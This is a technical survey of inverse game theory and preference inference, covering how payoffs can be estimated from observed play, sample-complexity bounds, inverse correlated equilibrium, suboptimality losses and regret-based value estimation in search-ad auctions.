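Players who are still learning would reveal which of these is true. With the original preferences they circle around the mixture, but with the reversed ones they would usually settle on (Up, Right) or (Down, Left). So behaviour away from equilibrium can be more informative than equilibrium play. But it rarely reveals the added term. Zhang and colleagues point out that typical no-regret algorithms respond only to differences between the payoffs of a player's own actions. The same is true of the learning rules in *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025), which behave identically in strategically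 equivalent games. The term would affect an agent that responds to the level of its payoff, for example by repeating any action that earns more than some target.

The scale of payoffs is also hard to infer from how a player learns. For a player using exponential weights, doubling all payoffs has the same effect as doubling the step size, and in models of noisy choice, scaling up payoffs has the same effect as reducing the noise.

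### What the ambiguity does and does not affect

An analyst who wants to predict play in the same game can choose any scale and any added term, since the equilibria will be the same. The prediction also holds if a rule change removes some actions, because the payoff differences between the remaining actions do not change.

To predict the effect of a rule change that involves money, the analyst has to know the scale of the payoffs, meaning how much money one unit is worth. In the earlier example, raising Row's payoff from Down by 0.5 moved Column's equilibrium frequency of Left from 50 to 75 percent. If Row's true payoffs were ten times as large and the bonus were still 0.5, the frequency would rise only to 52.5 percent. Auction data usually provide the scale, because a winning bidder's payoff falls by one dollar for each dollar they pay.

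The added term matters once players can influence each other. Players in the original prisoner's dilemma would sign a binding agreement to cooperate, and if they met repeatedly they might cooperate for fear of retaliation. In the modified game they would do neither. Anyone advising players on whether to negotiate therefore needs to know which game they are in, and cannot learn this from their one-off choices.

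Behaviour does not reveal who gains more from an outcome or whether one outcome has a higher total payoff than another, because each player's payoffs have a separate scale and a separate added term. Rescaling everyone's payoffs to run from 0 to 1 does not make them comparable. In *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026) compare Nash equilibrium with maximin, the cautious rule of choosing the strategy with the best worst case, and find that even the ranking of the two can change. For any Nash equilibrium, they construct a strategically equivalent game in which the equilibrium keeps its original payoffs but cautious players do at least as well. If both players have at least three actions and both randomise in the equilibrium, the construction can make cautious players strictly better off.

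Some markets have enough structure to avoid these problems. If bidders care only about what they win and pay, a bidder who loses and pays nothing earns zero. This fixes the added term, and measuring payoffs in money fixes the scale. An analyst can then measure how much value an auction loses. But the bids alone cannot confirm that bidders care only about what they win and pay.

### Estimating the whole feasible set

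The analyst can estimate the feasible set, which contains every payoff function consistent with the behaviour, instead of picking one function. Later information, such as that the game is symmetric, can narrow the set without a new analysis. The analyst can also compute a prediction from each function in the set. If the predictions all agree, the analyst does not need to know which function is correct to make that prediction.

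Barbara and colleagues worked out how much data this takes. In their setting, two players each have *n* actions and repeatedly play fixed mixed strategies, independently of each other, and all payoffs lie between −1 and 1. As in the standard method, the analyst treats the observed action frequencies as the players' strategies, but returns every pair of payoff tables for which those strategies form an equilibrium.

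To say how accurate such an estimate is, one needs a distance between sets. Barbara and colleagues use the Hausdorff distance. For sets *X* and *Y*, it is

$$H(X,Y) = \max\Big\{\sup_{x\in X}\inf_{y\in Y} d(x,y),\; \sup_{y\in Y}\inf_{x\in X} d(x,y)\Big\},$$

where *d* is the largest difference between corresponding entries of two payoff tables. In words, it is the greatest distance from any member of either set to the nearest member of the other. The intervals from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 1.5, for example, are 0.5 apart. Measuring in both directions matters, because otherwise an estimate containing only the all-zero tables, which always fit, would count as perfect. The goal is an estimate within ε of the true set with probability at least 1 − δ.

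If the players are at an exact equilibrium, no amount of data guarantees an accurate estimate of which payoffs are feasible, meaning consistent with the players' strategies. Suppose that Column always plays Left. If Row always plays Down, Row's payoff from Down must be at least as high as from Up. If Row instead plays Up with probability one in a million, the two payoffs must be equal, because players at equilibrium never use an inferior action. A thousand rounds will almost certainly look the same in both cases. But a payoff of 1 for Down and −1 for Up is feasible only in the first case, and at least one of those payoffs would have to change by 1 or more to be feasible in the second. However many rounds the analyst observes, Row could be playing Up too rarely for it to appear.

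The problem becomes solvable if every action that a player uses at all has at least some minimum probability $\pi_{\min}$. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, the number of rounds needed is then

$$\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\log\big(1/(1-\pi_{\min})\big)} + \frac{n+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The first part is the time needed to see the rarest action, and the second is the time needed to estimate the frequencies. With ten actions each, $\pi_{\min}$ = 0.01, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, they come to about 300 and 1,300 rounds, ignoring constant factors. This is the minimax rate, meaning no method can do substantially better in the worst case.

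For approximate equilibrium, let α be the most that either player could gain by switching. The minimum probability is then unnecessary, and the rate for small ε is

$$\frac{n+\log(1/\delta)}{\alpha\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

A player who takes an action with probability *p* that earns *d* less than the best one loses *pd* on average. If the action is rare enough, this loss stays within the tolerance however bad the action is, so the feasible set no longer jumps when a very rare action appears. But a small tolerance requires many rounds of data. The analyst must estimate action probabilities near α with a relative error of at most ε, which takes about 1/(αε²) rounds. In the example above, α = 0.05 raises the requirement to about 26,000 rounds, again before constant factors.

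Both rates are the same for zero-sum games as for general games. Knowing that a game is zero-sum shrinks the feasible set, because one payoff table must satisfy both players' conditions, but it does not reduce the data needed in the worst case. The zero-sum proofs need extra work because an analyst cannot estimate the general set and then keep only its zero-sum members. That may discard too many games, and keeping the nearly zero-sum members as well may include too many.

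These rates measure how precisely the analyst knows the feasible set, which may remain large even with unlimited data. The results also assume that the players' strategies stay fixed and that the analyst knows the tolerance. In the earlier stretch of play, Column played Left 80 percent of the time, Row played Up half the time, and *v* was really 2. With only *v* unknown, a tolerance of 0.1 gives a feasible set from 1 to 1.5, which excludes the true value. The set includes 2 only if the tolerance is at least 0.3, Row's actual regret, and at 0.3 it runs from 0.5 to 2.

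### Separating what an agent wants from how it decides

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that, without further assumptions, we cannot learn an agent's tolerance, or its way of deciding more generally, from the same behaviour we use to infer its payoffs. They consider one agent in a multi-step task, but their argument applies equally to each player in a game.

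Let π be the agent's policy, the rule for what it does in each situation, and suppose that the analyst knows π perfectly. The policy is produced by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, the decision procedure that turns *R* into a policy. A pair (*p*, *R*) explains the behaviour if *p*(*R*) = π. Any reward function can be part of such a pair, because a planner can output π whatever the reward function is. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function. Observing the agent in more environments does not help, since a planner can output the agent's behaviour there in the same way.

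A machine that acts on an inferred reward function could therefore do badly. Whatever it does, under at least one of the candidate reward functions it falls short of the best possible result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

When many hypotheses fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann formalise simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function. They then give three explanations that are extremely simple once one has the policy.

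| Way of deciding | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Follow π, whatever the reward | Zero everywhere |
| Take the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what π prescribes, 0 for anything else |
| Take the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what π prescribes, 0 for anything else |

If Row always plays Up, Row may be acting from habit without wanting anything, may like playing Up, or may hate playing Up and always choose the worst option.

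Adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function turns any program for a correct pair into a program for the policy. So no correct pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each explanation in the table needs only the policy and a few extra lines of code, so all three are close to the minimum length, and a preference for simplicity cannot reliably reject them.

Behaviour alone also cannot reveal the sign of the reward function. Reversing the signs of both *R* and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged, so a rational agent that wants *R* acts exactly like an anti-rational agent that wants −*R*. The second description is only slightly longer, so a preference for simpler descriptions does little to rule it out. A machine that used it to help the agent would work towards the opposite of what the agent wants.

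Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a reasonable explanation of human behaviour is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, because it must specify which choices are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one experiment, the digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable explanation would have to specify how much of each offer was due to this bias and explain why the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine.

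This conjecture is the weakest part of the argument, because a long explanation can still be the shortest one available. If people's behaviour does come from goals combined with a flawed way of pursuing them, describing both might be the most compact way to describe the behaviour, and the degenerate explanations would then be slightly longer. Reasoning similar to the conjecture's would count against inferring physical laws, since the history of the universe can always be described by the "law" that this history happens. But even if the conjecture is false, simplicity would favour the right explanation only by a small margin, and the margin over the version with reversed signs could depend on the programming language.

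### Where the missing information can come from

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what agents probably want or what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. People often agree when they judge one another's aims and mistakes, so they must already share some of these beliefs. Every behavioural model contains such an assumption, and even a fairly weak one can rule out a lot. If the analyst assumes only that Row does better than chance at getting what it wants, that excludes the habitual Row and the self-defeating Row, but not a Row that simply likes playing Up. To exclude that last one, the analyst must also restrict the payoffs, for example to the money each outcome brings.

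Analysts can also use behaviour in tasks where they already know the agent's objective. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this on simulated agents moving around a grid, some of them overconfident or short-sighted. They trained a neural network to reproduce an agent's decisions in tasks with known rewards, then kept the network fixed and searched for the rewards that would explain the agent's decisions in other tasks. This works only if the agent decides in much the same way in both sets of tasks, and people may well have different biases in different kinds of task.

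Shah and colleagues also tried the method without known rewards. Assuming that the agent uses one planner for all tasks is not enough, because an anti-rational planner with reversed rewards fits the behaviour in every task. They therefore also assumed that the agent is close to optimal. Learning the planner could give better estimates than assuming the wrong bias, but the neural network modelled planning imprecisely, and this lost more accuracy than the method gained.

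An agent's errors can help an analyst infer its payoffs if the analyst knows how the agent errs. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which an optimistic agent's choice reveals its reward and a rational agent's does not. In a similar case, suppose an agent can take a sure payoff of 1 or a 10 percent chance of a prize. A rational agent gambles only if the prize is worth more than 10, so it refuses whether the prize is worth 1 or 5. An optimist who believes the chance is 50 percent gambles if the prize is worth 5 but not if it is worth 1, so the analyst can tell from its choice which of the two values is correct.

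When there are several agents, an analyst who knows one agent's payoffs can use that agent's losses to estimate how well the others choose. Suppose again that Row plays Up 70 percent of the time and that Column, whose payoffs are known, plays Left half the time. Column then earns 0.2 less per round than it would by always playing Right. If the analyst assumes that Row's loss is no larger than Column's, *v* must lie between about 1.4 and 3.3. Assuming that Row makes no mistakes would give exactly 2. The range is more credible than the single value, but it still depends on the two players being similar, and Row might have less experience or less at stake. If nobody's payoffs are known, assuming that all the agents decide alike does not determine the sign of the payoffs, because the agents could all be anti-rational.

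Evidence about the decision process can also separate explanations that predict the same action. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker hand in which Alice must call or fold. Only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he probably will. Alice is acting rationally in both cases, though the objectives are opposite.

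If Alice were a computer program, the analyst could settle the matter by reading her code. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above one half, while the other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below one half. The analyst would still have to check that a variable labelled as the chance of winning represents that chance. If Alice were human, the analyst could wait for a hand in which she knows Bob's cards. This would remove the uncertainty about her beliefs, but the analyst would still have to assume that she tries to get what she wants.

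## Fitting payoffs to near-equilibrium and correlated play

Under the mildest departures from Nash equilibrium, agents still choose well given what the others do. Either they play an equilibrium but the record of their play contains errors, or their actions are correlated, as when drivers obey a traffic light. In both cases the analyst can still assume that no player gains much by deviating.

### Payoffs with few unknowns

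The no-deviation conditions, which are linear in the payoffs once behaviour is fixed, stay linear if the payoffs themselves depend linearly on a smaller set of unknowns. Suppose that player *i*'s payoff is $u_i(a) = \theta\cdot\varphi_i(a)$, where $\varphi_i(a)$ lists measurable features of the outcome, such as travel time and fuel, and θ lists the unknown weights on them. The condition for a correlated equilibrium becomes

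$$\Big(\sum_{a_{-i}} p(a_i,a_{-i})\,\big[\varphi_i(a_i,a_{-i}) - \varphi_i(a_i',a_{-i})\big]\Big)\cdot\theta \;\ge\; 0.$$

Everything in the large brackets comes from the data, so each condition is a single linear inequality in θ.

Kuleshov and Schrijvers use this to handle games whose payoff tables are too large to write down. With ten drivers and three roads, each driver's table has 59,049 entries. But if a driver's delay depends only on the road and how many drivers use it, 30 numbers describe every delay, one for each road and number of drivers. Games with such short descriptions are called succinct. In the ones Kuleshov and Schrijvers study, each joint action produces some of the outcomes on a list, and a player's payoff is the sum of those outcomes' values.

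The conditions still contain a sum over everything the other players might do, which is impossible to compute term by term for 50 drivers. Kuleshov and Schrijvers avoid this by grouping the combinations that lead to the same outcome. To find the coefficient on the delay of road 1 with four users, for example, the analyst needs only the probability that exactly three other drivers take road 1, and can calculate it by considering one driver at a time. The calculation takes polynomial time if the equilibrium is a mixture of a manageable number of distributions in which players choose independently, a form that includes any Nash equilibrium. It also takes polynomial time for several other families of games, including games on networks in which only neighbours affect each other. An analyst who observes the same drivers on days when different roads are closed can put all the inequalities into one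 linear program, which narrows the feasible set.

The program needs an extra condition to exclude all-zero payoffs, so Kuleshov and Schrijvers require the values to sum to one. In games on networks, this still allows constant payoffs. They suggest choosing the non-negative values with the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread, but constant values are the most even, so this would select the solution it is meant to avoid. A known payoff difference, such as a toll, would exclude constant payoffs.

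The problem becomes hard when the analyst does not know who affects whom. Kuleshov and Schrijvers consider several games among the same players, each with a short list of possible networks. They prove that it is NP-hard to find a network for every game together with payoffs that fit them all. Their proof turns a logical formula into a set of games. Each variable becomes a player who chooses True or False. Each clause, such as "*x* or not *y* or *z*", becomes a game in which one of the clause's three players has a link to an extra player, but the analyst does not know which one. The observed actions imply that players without the link are indifferent, and that the player with the link prefers the value that makes the clause true. Preferences are the same in every game, so choosing the links amounts to finding values that satisfy the whole formula. The problem is hard because the network can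 differ from game to game; if one unknown network applied to all of them, the analyst could run a linear program for each candidate.

### Matching regrets when no payoffs fit

Kuleshov and Schrijvers start from an exact equilibrium, which real data rarely provide. Suppose Column plays Left 80 percent of the time, Row independently plays Up half the time, and the analyst records 100 rounds.

| | Left | Right |
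|---|---|---|
| Up | 38 | 12 |
| Down | 42 | 8 |

Chance could easily produce these counts. But Row was right to play Up when it did only if *v* is at least 1.32, and right to play Down when it did only if *v* is at most 1.19, so no value of *v* fits both choices. If the two rows of the table were swapped, every value from 1.19 to 1.32 would fit.

In *Computational Rationalization*, Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2013) developed inverse correlated equilibrium, a method that does not require the observed play to be an equilibrium. It aims to predict joint behaviour, including in games the analyst has not seen.

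The analyst first lists deviations, which are rules such as "play Down whenever you would have played Up". For each deviation *f*, the regret features $r_f(a)$ are the changes in the player's outcome features from following *f* instead of playing their part of *a*. Their average over the record, multiplied by the weights θ, gives the player's average gain from the deviation. In the long run of the example above, Row would gain 0.5 − 0.4*v* per round by replacing Up with Down and 0.4*v* − 0.5 by replacing Down with Up. The analyst can calculate these coefficients without knowing *v*.

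The analyst then looks for a predicted distribution $\hat p$ under which the best deviation gains no more than it does in the record, whatever the weights are. This seems to require infinitely many conditions, one for each θ. Waugh and colleagues show that it is enough for each deviation's average features under the prediction to be a weighted average of the features in the record:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}[r_f] = \sum_{g}\eta_f(g)\,\mathbb{E}_{p}[r_g], \qquad \eta_f(g)\ge 0,\quad \sum_g \eta_f(g)=1.$$

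A weighted average cannot exceed its largest component, so the predicted regret is at most the observed regret for every θ. In the simplest version, called regret matching, each deviation has the same average features in the prediction as in the record.

Many distributions usually meet these conditions. Waugh and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, which has the form

$$\hat p(a)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(-\sum_f \theta_f\cdot r_f(a)\Big).$$

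Joint actions from which players would want to deviate therefore receive less probability. Of all the distributions that meet the conditions, this one has the smallest worst-case prediction error. But it has a separate weight vector $\theta_f$ for each deviation, so the analyst gets a prediction but no single estimate of the payoffs.

The method needs little data because it uses only averages. With *K* features and a list Φ of deviations,

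$$T \ge \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{2|\Phi|K}{\delta}$$

observations are enough to estimate every average to within a fraction ε of its largest possible size, with probability at least 1 − δ. Waugh and colleagues simulated seven drivers with four routes each. They recorded four features of every trip, though the drivers cared mainly about travel time and slightly about fuel. There are 84 ways for a driver to replace one route with another, so for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 the formula gives about 475 observations, although there are 16,384 joint actions. In practice the method came close to its best accuracy after only 16 observations. A simple tally of joint actions needed about 10,000 to overtake it.

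It also predicted behaviour after changes to the roads. When a new highway opened, its error was 3.09 bits, compared with 4.18 for logistic regression, about 6.8 for guessing and about 2.7 for the true distribution. Such predictions require the further assumption that regret in the new game is at most a fixed multiple of regret in the old one. This is plausible once drivers have had time to adjust, but less so in the first weeks after a road opens.

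The results on real data are more mixed. Waugh and colleagues used tax records to predict when six hotel chains would open or close hotels in 40 Texas counties. Their method, inverse correlated equilibrium, improved on a tally that ignored the counties' characteristics by 6.3 percent, compared with 2.6 percent for logistic regression. The advantage came entirely from predicting which chain would act, since the methods did equally well at predicting whether any chain would. In an experiment where students repeatedly decided whether to enter a market, inverse correlated equilibrium clearly beat logistic regression when both used only the game's payoffs. Adding summaries of earlier rounds improved both methods greatly and removed most of the difference, and with little data logistic regression did better. The summaries may have helped because the students were reacting to recent rounds, or simply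 because the summaries revealed differences between groups.

### Measuring the distance from equilibrium

An analyst who wants the payoffs themselves can choose those under which the observed behaviour is closest to equilibrium. This requires a loss, a number that measures how far each observation is from equilibrium under candidate payoff parameters θ.

When players choose continuous quantities such as prices or output, the usual approach starts from the slopes of their payoffs. Let $F(\theta;x)$ list the slope of each player's payoff in their own action, with the sign reversed. If payoffs are concave in each player's own action, *x* is an equilibrium exactly when $F(\theta;x)\cdot(x'-x)\ge 0$ for every allowed *x*′. This condition is called a variational inequality. In the inverse method, which Feik and colleagues attribute to a 2015 paper by Bertsimas, Gupta and Paschalidis, the analyst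 minimises the largest violation at the observed actions $\hat x$:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{VI}}(\theta;\hat x) = \max_{x}\;F(\theta;\hat x)\cdot(\hat x-x).$$

Feik and colleagues propose to add up what the players could actually gain. Their suboptimality loss is

$$\ell_{\mathrm{sub}}(\theta;\hat x)=\sum_i \max_{x_i}\big[u_i(x_i,\hat x_{-i};\theta)-u_i(\hat x;\theta)\big].$$

The suboptimality loss and the variational inequality loss can differ even for a single firm. Suppose it can produce between 0 and 1 unit and its profit from output *x* is 0.5*x* − *x*²/2, so its best output is 0.5. The analyst records 0.6. The suboptimality loss is 0.005, the profit the firm could gain by moving to 0.5. The slope of profit at 0.6 is −0.1. The variational inequality loss is 0.06, the profit the firm would gain by cutting output to zero if the slope stayed at −0.1.

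If payoffs are linear in θ, the gain from any deviation is linear in θ too. Maxima of linear functions are convex, as are sums of those maxima, so the suboptimality loss is convex and every local minimum is a global one. The loss is also proportional to the scale of θ, so the analyst must fix that scale, for example by requiring non-negative weights that sum to one.

Neither loss directly measures how well the fitted model predicts actions. The predictability loss $\ell_{\mathrm{pred}}$ does, since it is the squared distance from the observed actions to the nearest equilibrium under θ. But to minimise it the analyst has to compute equilibria again and again. Feik and colleagues prove that the suboptimality loss lies between the other two:

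$$\Big(\mu-\frac{L}{2}\Big)\,\ell_{\mathrm{pred}}\;\le\;\ell_{\mathrm{sub}}\;\le\;\ell_{\mathrm{VI}}.$$

Here *L* limits how quickly the slope of a player's payoff changes with their own action, and μ measures how strongly the players' incentives pull them back towards equilibrium. Formally, $(F(x)-F(x'))\cdot(x-x')\ge\mu\,\lVert x-x'\rVert^2$ for all *x* and *x*′. The upper bound holds because a concave function never rises above its tangent.

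The lower bound is useful only if μ > *L*/2, in which case a small suboptimality loss guarantees that the fitted model's equilibrium is close to the observed actions. For example, suppose several firms sell in one market, where the price is α − β*Q* for total output *Q* and producing *x* costs a firm *cx* + γ*x*²/2. Then μ = β + γ and *L* = 2β + γ, so μ − *L*/2 = γ/2. The guarantee therefore holds when γ > 0, meaning that each extra unit costs more to produce than the last, but not when marginal cost is constant.

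To minimise the loss, the analyst starts with a guess for θ and computes each player's best response to the others' observed actions. The average difference between the features of these best responses and the features of the observed actions gives the direction in which the loss rises. The analyst moves θ the other way and repeats, without computing an equilibrium at any step. Feik and colleagues use mirror descent, a form of gradient descent that can keep the weights positive and summing to one. After *T* steps, the loss at the average of the guesses is within a constant times 1/√*T* of the lowest possible loss.

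Feik and colleagues tested this on 50 simulated games with 20 firms in 7 markets, where each firm sold in only some of the markets. The analyst had to infer demand and costs from 20 noisy observations of equilibrium output and then predict output under new demand conditions. With almost no noise, both methods gave nearly perfect predictions. When the noise reached about 5 percent of equilibrium output, the error of the variational inequality method rose sharply, while that of the suboptimality method grew slowly. With noisy data, more observations made the variational inequality method worse. They explain that this method can reduce the violations by making the fitted payoffs almost flat, so that no output looks much worse than another.

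This advantage disappears in games with finitely many actions. A player's expected payoff is linear in the probabilities of their own mixed strategy, so it equals its tangent and the two losses are equal.

### A contest between payoffs and deviations

Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, minimise the same sum of gains, but for a single strategy profile that they assume is an exact equilibrium. They treat the problem as a contest between a stabiliser, who chooses payoff parameters to make the observed play look rational, and a destabiliser, who looks for profitable deviations. If payoffs are concave in each player's own action and the gains from deviating are convex in the parameters, the stabiliser and destabiliser can improve their choices by small gradient steps, and their average choices approach a solution in polynomial time. The set of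 parameters that fit is then convex, even if the game's equilibria form a complicated set.

A solution may differ from the true parameters. For each setting, Goktas and colleagues simulated 500 markets in which buyers with fixed budgets compete for goods. The table gives the share of markets in which their algorithm recovered the true parameters.

| Buyers' preferences | Only budgets unknown | Budgets and tastes unknown |
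|---|---|---|
| Linear (goods can replace each other) | 100% | 12% |
| Leontief (goods needed in fixed proportions) | 36.8% | 1% |
| Cobb–Douglas (fixed budget share for each good) | 100% | 99.6% |

With linear preferences and unknown tastes, the algorithm usually found the wrong parameters, yet they explained the observed behaviour almost perfectly, with an average total gain from deviating of only 0.012. The wrong parameters therefore reflect the ambiguity described in the previous section rather than a failure of the optimisation. With Leontief preferences, the remaining gains were about 0.2, so the algorithm often failed to explain the behaviour at all, probably because Leontief payoffs have kinks where gradients do not exist.

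Often the analyst sees only samples of play, or summaries such as total demand, and must find both the payoffs and an equilibrium that would produce these data. This again requires computing equilibria, which is difficult, and Goktas and colleagues guarantee only that their method finds a point where small changes bring no improvement. They fitted such a model to hourly electricity prices in Spain, and its mean squared error on later prices was half that of ARIMA, a standard forecasting method. This is evidence that the model is useful for forecasting, but it does not show that consumers have the payoffs in the model.

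### Choosing one answer from many

When many parameter values fit the data, an optimisation routine may return one on the edge of the feasible set, where a slight change in the data would exclude it. In *Inverse Game Theory: An Incenter-Based Approach*, Cui, Yu and colleagues (2025) choose the parameters farthest from any edge. If payoffs are linear in the parameter vector θ and only their scale is free, the feasible set is a cone, and its incenter is the direction whose angle to the nearest edge is largest.

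If we swap the two rows of counts in the earlier table for the Row and Column game and treat Row's payoff from Down as unknown too, the ratio of *v* to that payoff can be anything from 1.19 to 1.32. Plotted with the two payoffs as axes, the feasible set is a narrow wedge. The line that bisects it has a ratio of 1.25, which happens to be the ratio that the long-run frequencies imply.

Finding the incenter is a convex problem, but it has one constraint for every alternative joint action in every observation. Cui and colleagues therefore replace the constraints with a loss, which adds a margin to the violation of the variational inequality. The margin grows with the distance between the alternative and observed actions. The loss still has a minimum when no parameters fit exactly, so the analyst can use it for players who are only near equilibrium. Minimising it gave more accurate results than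 earlier methods in simulations of price competition, traffic and games where only the total of the others' actions matters. The margin protects against small errors in any direction, but if all the observations err in the same direction, the whole wedge moves, including its centre.

### Correlated play at an intersection

In *Inverse Learning in 2 × 2 Games*, Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko (2026) compared several behavioural models on the same data. In their games, two drivers approach an intersection and each decides whether to go or wait. The set of correlated equilibria of such a game has five corners with known formulas, and every correlated equilibrium is a weighted average of these corners. One of their two estimators fits the payoffs and corner weights that make the observed actions most likely. The second assumes that each driver responds to the other's last action, usually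 but not always with the better reply. They also tested an older method that uses linear programming to find payoffs for which the observed frequencies are an approximate correlated equilibrium.

When Aguirre Salazar and colleagues drew the data from a correlated equilibrium of a traffic game, the corner method's average error in the payoff weights was 0.017 with 2,000 observations, compared with 0.043 for the noisy-response method and 0.111 for linear programming. This test favours the corner method because the data came from the model it assumes. In a final test, simulated drivers acted without any coordinating signal. The researchers report that the two correlated-equilibrium methods no longer fitted well, while the noisy-response model predicted 72.6 percent of actions correctly. They give no accuracy for the other methods in this test, so the size of the difference is unknown.

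The corner method also cannot single out one set of payoffs when conditions never vary. Four joint actions have only three independent frequencies, but the model has four free corner weights as well as the payoffs. Any payoffs whose set of correlated equilibria contains the observed frequencies fit equally well, and more data from the same conditions cannot separate them. In the traffic game, speeds and distances vary between encounters, which gives the analyst more information for distinguishing payoffs.

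### Why tolerating noise does not correct for learning

All these methods allow for deviations from equilibrium, but the estimates are reliable only if the deviations roughly cancel out. Those of a player who is still learning may not. Suppose again that Column plays Left 80 percent of the time and Row plays Up half the time, while the true *v* is 2. Up earns 0.8*v* and Down earns 1, so Row's suboptimality loss is

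$$\max(0.8v,\,1)-\tfrac12(0.8v+1)=\tfrac12\,\lvert 0.8v-1\rvert.$$

Column's loss is zero because Left and Right earn the same against an even split. The total loss is therefore zero at *v* = 1.25 and 0.3 at the true value, so an analyst who minimises this total gets the same wrong answer as one who assumes exact equilibrium.

Later data may not help either. Suppose Left falls to 60 percent in a second block of equal length while Row still plays Up half the time. The second block's loss is ½|0.6*v* − 1|, which is zero at *v* ≈ 1.67. But the average of the two losses is still lowest at 1.25, because Left is more frequent in the first block, so an error in *v* changes Row's payoffs more there.

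The same imbalance affects players who circle around the equilibrium forever. If Column's probability of playing Left swings between 80 and 20 percent, its average over full cycles gives the correct *v* = 2. Computing the loss from the strategies at each moment and minimising its average over the same cycles gives about 1.5. Computing the loss from single actions is even less accurate. Row would appear to make a mistake whenever the players chose (Up, Right) or, if *v* is above 1, (Down, Left), and the loss would be lowest at *v* = 1. In this game the analyst should average Column's play over full cycles before computing the loss, but that requires a record long enough to show where a cycle begins and ends.

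## Inferring values from low regret

Regret avoids part of this problem because it compares a player's total payoff over the whole record with the payoff from one fixed action, instead of evaluating each moment separately. Over a full cycle of the circling players, Row's regret is ½|0.5*v* − 1|, which is zero at the true value, *v* = 2. The record must still cover full cycles, but the analyst no longer has to average Column's play first.

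The method of Nekipelov and colleagues assumes only that an agent had low regret, meaning that it did about as well as it would have done with its best fixed action. The agent may use any learning algorithm, and it doesn't need a stable strategy or correct beliefs about its rivals. Since the analyst does not know how small the agent's regret was, the method treats regret as a second unknown alongside the agent's value.

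### An inequality for every alternative bid

Nekipelov and colleagues studied generalised second-price auctions for search advertising. The search engine ranks ads by bid, adjusted by a score for each advertiser. When a user clicks an ad, the advertiser pays the lowest bid that would have kept its position.

Let *v* be the value of a click to one advertiser. Given what everyone else did in period *t*, a bid of *b* would have brought a click with probability $P_t(b)$ at an expected cost of $C_t(b)$, for a payoff of $vP_t(b) - C_t(b)$. If the advertiser actually bid $b_t$, its regret is at most ε when, for every fixed bid *b*,

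$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[vP_t(b_t)-C_t(b_t)\big]\;\ge\;\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[vP_t(b)-C_t(b)\big]-\varepsilon.$$

Let Δ*P*(*b*) and Δ*C*(*b*) be the average changes in clicks and cost from always bidding *b*. Collecting the terms in *v* on one side gives

$$v\,\Delta P(b)\;\le\;\Delta C(b)+\varepsilon.$$

In other words, the extra clicks from always bidding *b* can be worth at most ε more than they would have cost. The analyst finds Δ*P* and Δ*C* by rerunning the recorded auctions with the alternative bid. This requires knowing the auction rules and the rivals' bids, but not assuming that the bidders are at equilibrium.

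The rationalizable set contains every pair (*v*, ε) that satisfies the inequality for all *b*. For any one bid, the inequality is linear in *v* and ε, so the pairs that satisfy it lie on one side of a straight line. Any weighted average of two pairs in the set therefore also satisfies the inequality for every bid, so the set is convex.

To find the possible values at a given ε, the analyst divides by Δ*P*(*b*). Bids that would have brought more clicks give upper limits on *v*. Bids that would have brought fewer give lower limits, because dividing by a negative number reverses the inequality:

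$$\max_{b:\,\Delta P(b)<0}\frac{\Delta C(b)+\varepsilon}{\Delta P(b)}\;\le\; v\;\le\;\min_{b:\,\Delta P(b)>0}\frac{\Delta C(b)+\varepsilon}{\Delta P(b)}.$$

Suppose that an advertiser switched between a low and a high bid, with these results.

| | Clicks per day | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Actual bids | 100 | $120 |
| Always bidding low | 80 | $80 |
| Always bidding high | 120 | $150 |

Always bidding low would have saved $40 and lost 20 clicks, so *v* is at least 2 − ε/20 dollars. Always bidding high would have brought 20 more clicks for $30, so *v* is at most 1.5 + ε/20. If ε is 0, no value satisfies both limits. The smallest ε that works is $5 a day, which gives *v* = $1.75, while an ε of $10 allows any value from $1.50 to $2. The advertiser has regret at every value because it tended to bid high on expensive days. Tossing a coin each day to choose the bid would have brought the same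 100 clicks for $115, on average.

An analyst who wants a single estimate can take the value with the least regret, here $1.75. But *Learning and Trust in Auction Markets* (Jalaly, Nekipelov and Tardos, 2017) points out that the regret inferred this way is only a lower bound on the agent's actual regret. If the advertiser's actual regret was $15 a day, its value could be anywhere from $1.25 to $2.25. Similarly, when Column plays Left 80 percent of the time, Row's rationalizable set includes the true pair of *v* = 2 and a regret of 0.3, but the least-regret value is again 1.25.

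### How much data the method needs

The boundary of the rationalizable set depends on one curve, which gives the extra cost of each possible increase in clicks. Estimating the set therefore comes down to estimating that curve from a sample of auctions. If the curve's slope is bounded, Nekipelov and colleagues show that with *N* sampled auctions the Hausdorff distance between the estimated and true sets shrinks at the rate

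$$\Big(\frac{\log N}{N}\Big)^{1/3}.$$

An earlier method, which assumes that advertisers are in a static Nash equilibrium, estimates their values with an error of order $N^{-1/3}$. Without that assumption, the error rate is larger by a factor of only $(\log N)^{1/3}$, or about 2.4 for a million auctions. Like other feasible sets, though, the rationalizable set can be wide even with unlimited data. If an advertiser already gets every click it could, no bid has a positive $\Delta P$, so the set includes arbitrarily high values for that advertiser.

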